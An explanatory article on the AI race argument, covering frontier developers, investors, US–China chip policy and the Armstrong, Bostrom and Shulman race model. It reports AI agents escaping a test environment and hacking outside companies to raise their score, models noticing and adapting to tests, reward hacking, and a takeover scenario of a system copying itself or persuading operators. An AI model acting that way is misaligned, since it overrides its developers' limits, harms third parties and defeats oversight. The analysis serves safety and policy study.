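# The race to build the most capable AI and the risk that the first to succeed causes a catastrophe by accident

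## What does the worry about an AI race claim?

An AI race is a competition in which each party's reward depends on reaching a level of AI capability before the others. The main competitors are frontier developers, the organisations that build AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Chinese companies are narrowing the gap, and investors and governments fund the work and expect results. Many researchers, and lately several heads of frontier developers, worry that a race makes competitors less careful than they would choose to be alone. They fear that the first developer to build a system it cannot control could accidentally cause an irreversible catastrophe.

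### The argument

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make nearly the whole of this argument in one place, with the United States and China as the competitors. Other writers have companies in mind. In either version it rests on five premises:

1. Several parties compete to build the most capable AI.
2. Competition lowers their caution: each spends less time and money on safety than it would with no rival near.
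3. Less caution raises the chance that people lose control of an AI system.
4. The first mover, meaning the party that first builds or deploys AI at a decisive level of capability, could make a mistake from which there is no recovery.
5. No party can remove the danger by stopping alone, because the others would carry on.

If all five hold, a race makes an accidental catastrophe more likely than it would be if the same people built the same technology without rivals. Someone can accept this and still think a catastrophe improbable. Even developers who all care about safety could end up in a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its safety standards because the others do or might.

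The worry would be different if any one of its premises were false. If competition didn't reduce caution, a race would mostly bring the same dangers sooner, which might still be bad because researchers would have less time to prepare. If people could always repair the damage, AI might become safer the way aviation did, with investigators studying each crash to make the next aircraft safer. And if one party could end the danger by stopping, it would be enough to persuade the leader to stop.

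### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and people disagree about when or whether anyone will.

Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. The argument concerns systems with both problems, since a misaligned system that its operators can switch off is only a faulty product. Such a system could do harm without hating anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill for a hydroelectric scheme without any malice toward ants.

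A mistake is unrecoverable if people lose the ability to repair the damage, regardless of its size. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population over a wide area but leaves room for eventual recovery, and cites the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. It reserves "existential" for harms from which humanity could never recover its full potential, either because it goes extinct or because it permanently loses power over its own future. People usually make technology safe by learning from failures, but after an existential harm nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

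### Where safety work costs time

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from an enormous number of adjustable numerical values rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing and computer code. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the values slightly to improve the next one. This stage takes weeks or months on a huge number of specialised chips.

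The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and a numerical score called a reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. The reward only stands in for what the developer wants. As Rendall and colleagues explain, capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it, and many different goals can produce the same high-scoring behaviour, so the developer sees what the model does but knows little about why.

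Staff and outside evaluators then test what the model can do (such as break into a computer network), whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it breaks rules when that helps it finish a task. A known weakness of these tests is that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt to it. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

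The last step is release, when the company sells access to the model, sometimes to a small group of customers before the general public, and watches for trouble. By then, its own employees may have been using the model for some time, including for automated AI research, which means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next ones. A dangerous system can therefore do harm before any customer uses it.

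Safety work can slow the developer at every point on this path. If an engineer halts a training run to find out why a model is cheating, the run makes no progress in the meantime. Serious tests take time, and a model that fails needs more training before the test is repeated. Limiting a model's release reduces revenue. People and chips assigned to safety research are unavailable for making the next model more capable. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a security breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a pause matters little to a developer with no rivals, but it may matter a great deal if a competitor is a few weeks behind.

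Not all safety work slows a developer down in the race, since a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. The argument is about the checks whose only benefit is preventing an accident.

### Accident, misuse and war

An accident, in this argument, is harm that no person intended. The breach that led to OpenAI's pause is a small and recoverable example. OpenAI had put AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, into a closed environment to measure their hacking skills. The agents escaped onto the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on the test. The agents acted deliberately in one sense, but the breach still counts as an accident because nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack those companies.

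Misuse is different because a person intends the harm. When someone uses an AI system to help design a new pathogen, the system may be working exactly as its developer built it to. Better alignment could make misuse worse if it only means that the system obeys whoever gives it instructions.

The race could lead to war even if no AI system goes wrong. A government might bomb a rival's data centres if it believed the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Rendall and colleagues treat war as a separate risk of racing, alongside losing the race and losing control of AI. They doubt that either the United States or China would lightly attack a nuclear power over its computers, but they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

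These categories can overlap. A thief might steal a model and then lose control of it, and a war could push generals to rely on systems that nobody has tested properly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists several routes by which a misaligned and unstoppable system might come into use: its developers fail to recognise the misalignment, for instance, or the system gets out without anyone deciding to deploy it, or someone deploys it on purpose. The paper lists unsafe development races separately, among the social conditions that make such events more likely. That seems the right place for them, because a race might lead somebody to miss a fault, but the fault still has to exist.

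### From Good to "Pacing the Frontier"

The oldest part of the argument is that a very capable machine could improve itself. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

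The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage tend to trim it. Good opened the 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A few paragraphs later, he wrote his best-known line, that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind. According to a page of quotations from Barrat's book at Roanoke College, the reason was that international competition would keep people from stopping the machines from taking over.

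In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave competition a larger part, arguing that if several projects are close to success and the first stands to gain a great deal, each may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, adds that even a selfish team has some reason to be careful, because winning would be worth nothing to a team that took no precautions at all. Competition would then usually leave safety below the level everyone would like, but above zero. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model.

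For some years the discussion stayed mostly among academics and a small circle of AI researchers. TIME reported that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement did not mention competition, which was central to a later one, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by late July 2026. The signers wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself, and they asked the American government to help prepare a way of slowing down together.

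### Which premises are in dispute

Hardly anyone denies that the companies compete. In September 2026, American state legislators started from the premise that AI labs "race to create ever more powerful AI systems" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, New York State Assembly, 2026). It is much less clear whether governments are racing too. Rendall and colleagues find that the story of a contest with China has taken hold in Washington, but see little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first.

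Many people inside the companies think competition lowers caution. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signers, wrote that competitive pressure by default favours whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. The researcher Miles Brundage, however, commenting on Bostrom's chapter in the reading-group guide, doubted that safety and capability trade off as cleanly as the simple model assumes, since customers may reward careful firms and some safety work makes systems more useful. Mowshowitz thinks the labs spend less on safety than would serve their own commercial interest. If he is right, part of the shortfall comes from bad judgement and would remain even without competition.

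Whether less caution would lead to loss of control depends on how likely serious misalignment is, and experts disagree widely about that. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, forty percent gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to arrive at good values by itself, while others answer that a machine might understand morality and still not act on it.

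The most contested premise is probably that the first mover's mistake could be unrecoverable. That would require a system that gains power faster than people can react, or one that hides its intentions until they can no longer stop it. Rendall and colleagues consider this possible, and call it a fallacy that people could simply switch the system off, because a superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators not to. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one project could get so far ahead of the rest of the world, because intelligence consists of many separate skills and there is no single place to improve it. Other sceptics note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would give people time to notice a problem and respond.

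People widely agree that stopping alone would be futile, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" take it as a reason to coordinate. Axios reports that many companies and policymakers in the United States fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, which is a reason to keep going. But a party that cannot remove the danger alone may still be able to reduce it. During the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think a country that learned how to align AI would have the same motive to share what it knew, since no state gains when a rival loses control.

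## Who is competing, and is it really a race?

Companies, investors and governments all take part in the competition to build the most capable AI. They stand to gain different things, and not all of them act as if coming second means losing.

### Companies

A frontier developer needs paying customers above all. It spends heavily on a model before anyone buys access, and many customers can easily switch to a rival's better model. Revenue pays for the chips used to train the next model. A leading company can also more easily hire the few people who know how to build such systems, since they tend to want to work on the best ones. If automated AI research succeeds, even a short lead might grow, because the company with the best model could use it to build the next.

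Stock market listings add to the pressure. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. On one weekend in September 2026, Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei. AI stocks fell the following week.

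The evidence for a race among these companies is strong, partly because the participants describe it themselves. As Martin reads their position, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Far more organisations share their goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most of them probably couldn't pay to build a frontier model today.

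### Investors

A venture capital fund buys part of a young company and makes its profit when it sells the stake, often after the company goes public, so it wants the valuation to rise within a few years. A large technology company may also want products it can sell. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are investing state money in national AI industries, and the Middle East Institute describes each country as seeking the upper hand in its region.

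The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. The fund paid for DeepSeek's early research, so DeepSeek didn't have to promise outside investors a quick return. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

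Spending on AI is now large enough to affect whole economies. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Stargate, an American data-centre project that President Donald Trump endorsed, is planned to cost $500 billion, and its backers justify it by the need to stay competitive. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP next year. Slowing down would therefore hurt many people financially, even if they have never bought shares in an AI company.

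Investors also try to influence the rules. Transformer reports that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates friendly to the industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in a 2024 essay to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial stake in the race, though someone who sincerely believed the essay's argument would have made the same investments.

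### Governments

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between two things states could win, military supremacy and economic supremacy. A government seeking military supremacy has every reason to guard its best systems closely. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, had this kind of supremacy in mind when he said that the leading nation in AI would become the leading military power, as National Herald reported in *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. Economic supremacy is more like securing a supply of oil than building a nuclear weapon. The word "race" fits the military contest better than the economic one, because a country with the world's second-largest AI industry would still be rich, while a country whose rival could disarm it might have nothing left to compete for.

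The United States has a large lead in computing power. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, puts its share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. He gives no source for these shares, so they are best treated as rough. Counts by country can also mislead, because a chip in Malaysia rented by a company in Beijing adds to Malaysia's total. Until late 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips could apparently still rent time on them in data centres abroad, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary in the National Law Review.

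The US government owns little of this capacity. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is about seven times the 2024 figure. The government mostly supports private companies by removing rules, speeding up construction and buying their products. In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the AI Now Institute argues that the idea of an arms race with China is valuable to American AI companies because it brings them this kind of support.

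### What Washington says

American fears of losing to China go back at least to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions the commission's recommendation alongside the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and says it is imperative that the United States and its allies win.

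*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, saying in similar terms that America must beat China in the AI race. The paper argues that such language has led the country to sacrifice regulation at home.

Trump has gone further than most in treating AI as a race. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Later that month he said the contest would have a winner and a loser, and he doubted that anyone could take second place (Moskovsky Komsomolets, *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа*, 2026). In November he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States led the world in superintelligence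 (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Trump prefers "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general, so he wasn't announcing a machine far more capable than people.

These statements show that American leaders believe in a race, or find it useful to say so, but they disagree about what winning means. Several officials under President Joe Biden thought that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and that the first country to reach it would keep its advantage permanently, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its supply of chips. Some of Trump's advisers reject that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the president's chief AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. Transformer points out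 that the reason for withholding chips becomes much weaker once the goal is no longer to reach AGI first. A country can win a contest to sell the most chips and software without building a system that nobody can control.

### Who benefits from the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy, makes the best-known argument against the race narrative in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the narrative almost only in the West. In his view, the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Many people who promote the race narrative stand to gain from it through investments and looser rules.

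He and three co-authors then traced the lobbying in *When the chips are down* (2026), and one of them summarised the findings for Transformer. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website financed by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models before release, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission to the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres and looser copyright law.

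This record is good evidence that companies use the race to get what they want. It is much weaker evidence about China, because a claim that serves a company's interests can still be true. The article also acknowledges that some people who make the claim have sincere and legitimate concerns.

### What Beijing appears to want

China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The state planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its goals five years from now. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power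 in one place, which a serious state programme to build AGI would require, according to Transformer.

Xi Jinping, China's president, talks about AI differently from Trump. In July 2026 he called its development a "symphony of international cooperation" and offered to help poorer countries, The Daily Jagran reports. Speeches like this deserve less weight than the planning documents, because a country in second place has reason to favour sharing.

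Some evidence suggests that China is racing. Its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The wording is cautious, but it puts the goal on the state's agenda. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, acknowledge an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines* cites a one-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the state-owned Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice presumably means that Beijing thinks they know something valuable.

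A shortage of money and chips also limits China's ambitions. Zhipu raised around $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, a small amount compared with what American developers receive. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues in the Transformer article that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies that have less of it. Several prominent Chinese scientists also believe that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

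None of this rules out a race between American and Chinese developers. If a race required a central state programme with its own computing power, the United States wouldn't be in one either, since its frontier developers are also private companies. The evidence counts against the idea that two governments are racing to build superintelligence. It has less bearing on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba would cut corners to catch up with OpenAI, or whether OpenAI would do so to stay ahead.

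Some critics question whether there is anything to win. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true technological dominance, and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that racing isn't worthwhile. Their argument would hold even if China badly wanted superintelligence, but it depends on how long a technical lead lasts, which nobody knows in advance.

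### What the chip trade shows

Export policy may be better evidence than speeches of whether governments think they are in a race, because it requires them to give something up. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, could sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was then roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), and the best ones remained off limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which had previously presumed it would refuse such sales, began judging each application separately. Its conditions included a 25 percent tariff and a cap on Chinese shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers.

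By May the department had approved 879,868 chips of this class for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Approvals aren't completed sales, but a government that believed the next two years would decide the balance of power would hardly have granted them. Rendall and colleagues take the looser export restrictions as a sign that Washington hadn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. The change fits much better with the aim of having the world run on American technology.

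China then turned many of the chips away. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. This is hard to reconcile with an all-out sprint, in which a government would take every chip it could get. A government preparing for a long rivalry might well accept slower progress now to stop depending on its rival's suppliers.

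In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened American policy again with a rule to restrict Chinese companies' rented access to advanced chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Nvidia stopped shipping even the H200s it had permission to sell, without saying why. The loosening of 2026 therefore supports the sceptics less than it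 did a few months earlier, although the treasury secretary said that no further limits on the older chips were necessary.

### How belief in a race can start one

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other state responds, the first sees the response as a threat, and both end up worse off even if neither wanted a conflict.

Whether a country races can depend on what it believes its rival will do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government values the outcome at 4 if both countries hold back, 3 if it races while its rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Its rival has the same preferences, so both countries like mutual restraint best. Let *p* be the probability that the government assigns to its rival racing. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is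 worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*, so racing looks better when *p* is above one third. A misleading intelligence report or a successful lobbying campaign could raise the government's estimate above that level without any change in what either country wants. If the government then starts to race where its rival can see it, the rival becomes almost certain that it is racing and races too, which makes the government's mistaken belief correct.

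Governments are likely to misjudge who is ahead in AI. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions. American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

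Parts of this pattern already appear in the chip trade. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earth metals used to make chips, a step Washington described as a response to American sanctions, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the November 2026 rule, The Vanguard reported in *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Rhodium Group, in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, calls this a snowball effect and warns that a cornered China might seek leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. So far, though, each side has mostly tried to hinder the other or depend on it less, which is different from abandoning caution to reach superintelligence first.

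Talk of a race may also weaken the people who could prevent one. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting there had pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and said it made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety rules. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, also raises the concern that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling.

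A security dilemma assumes that both sides would prefer to hold back if they could trust each other. Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to race doubt that the Chinese Communist Party would. They expect it to seek superintelligence as soon as it understands what the technology could do. If they are right, American restraint would only help China catch up. The public evidence doesn't show that Beijing has decided to seek superintelligence. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a channel for discussing AI incidents, but that doesn't rule out such a decision later.

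## Why would competition make a developer less careful?

Suppose two developers, A and B, are building the same kind of AI system. Each can do all the safety work it thinks necessary, or skip some of it to finish sooner. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each developer. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI*, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use them for two states deciding whether to race. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

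| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A cuts safety | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both developers do better if both are careful (3 each) than if both cut safety (2 each). But if B is careful, A can get 4 instead of 3 by cutting safety, and if B cuts safety, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by staying careful. A therefore cuts safety whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, the two governments would both have held back if they had trusted each other. Trust isn't enough here, because a developer gains by cutting safety even when it is certain that its rival won't.

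Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this table describes the choice states face. They think racing adds so much danger, even for the winner, that it is in nobody's interest unless a rival is certain to race. For companies, the numbers in the table depend on what happens to a firm that sells something unsafe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't abandon safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers already penalize these companies for their failures. For example, if any developer that cut safety were fined 1.5, cutting safety would be worth 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a careless one. A developer would then do better by being careful if it thought its rival was more likely than not to be careful too.

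Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, expect companies to have weaker incentives to be careful in AI than in other industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

### A model of the race

A table with two choices can't show how much safety a developer would give up, or whether a third competitor would make things worse. Armstrong and colleagues built a model that can. They circulated it in 2013 as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, three years before it appeared in a journal. It has five rules:

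- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first and wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

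Enmity, written *e*, is how much a team loses if a rival, rather than the team itself, succeeds safely. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 2, a team with a capability of 1.2 and no precautions scores 1.2 and beats even the most capable team possible at full safety, which scores 1. If μ is 10, capabilities usually differ by several points, while dropping every precaution still gains a team only one point.

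In the model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety because it would have nothing to gain from speed, so all the danger comes from competition. Real developers could have accidents even without rivals, so the percentages below cover only the risk that a race might add.

### How far safety falls

Armstrong and colleagues start with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are all in the same position, the solution is a safety level *s* that no team would want to abandon if all the others chose it. Each of the *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*.

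Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, and because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width μ, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. If a rival wins, the team can expect *s*(1 − *e*), and if it wins itself it can expect *s*. The difference is *se*, so the extra chance of winning is worth:

ε × *se*/μ

The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. In those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses:

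ε × 1/*n*

At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal. Setting *se*/μ equal to 1/*n* gives:

*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity between them, and rises when capability matters more.

Safety stops falling at this level because taking the win from a rival is worth only *se*, which shrinks as the teams become more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little, then a little more in response to the others.

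With five teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, safety falls to 2/5 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Each team has a one in five chance of winning, and the winner has a two in five chance of avoiding disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.08. If all five kept complete safety, it would be 0.2, two and a half times as much. Every team would therefore benefit from an agreement to be careful, but each would gain by breaking it, as in the two-player table.

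### When teams know more

Suppose each team learns its own capability, *x*, but not anyone else's. The same kind of balancing gives:

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

Weak teams now cut safety the most. A weak team seldom wins, and the risk it adds harms it only if it wins, so it loses little by taking that risk. Stronger teams cut less, but still cut some to stay ahead of weaker ones. With two teams and maximum enmity, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 out of a maximum of 1, while a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1.

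If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently if *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, the highest safety level at which the runner-up won't try to overtake, or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

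Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. With μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |

These figures are useful for comparing situations, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real developers. Halving the enmity between two teams nearly halves the danger if they have any information. Going from two teams to five raises the danger sharply in every column, and what the teams know makes much less difference when there are five.

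### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

In a race between two teams with maximum enmity, the stronger team might have a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25 percent risk of disaster. If it discovers that its rival is at 1.2, its lead is only 0.3, so it cuts its safety level to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. If it discovers that its rival is at 0.4, its lead is large enough for it to choose complete safety, and the risk disappears. Averaged over every weaker rival it might have, discovering the rival's capability raises the risk from 25 percent to about 33 percent.

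The difference grows as capability becomes more important, that is, as μ increases. When teams know only their own capability, a very risky win requires a weak winner, so every team must be weak. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ*ⁿ*. When capabilities are public, a risky win requires only that the two best teams be close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent if capabilities are private and 9.7 percent if they are public.

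Armstrong and colleagues note an exception in which public information can be safer than private information, when enmity and the importance of capability (μ) are both low. If two teams have an enmity of 0.1 and μ is 2, the formulas give a 4.9 percent chance of disaster with public information and 10.1 percent with private. A runner-up that can see a stronger team, and hardly minds losing to it, will let it win unless the gap is tiny. A weak team that can't see its rivals has less reason to become careful, because that might hand the win to an even weaker and more careless team.

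The other exception is that adding teams, which usually increases the danger, can reduce it when teams don't know one another's capabilities and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. This is hardly a reason to break up a developer, since the new teams would already know about one another's capabilities.

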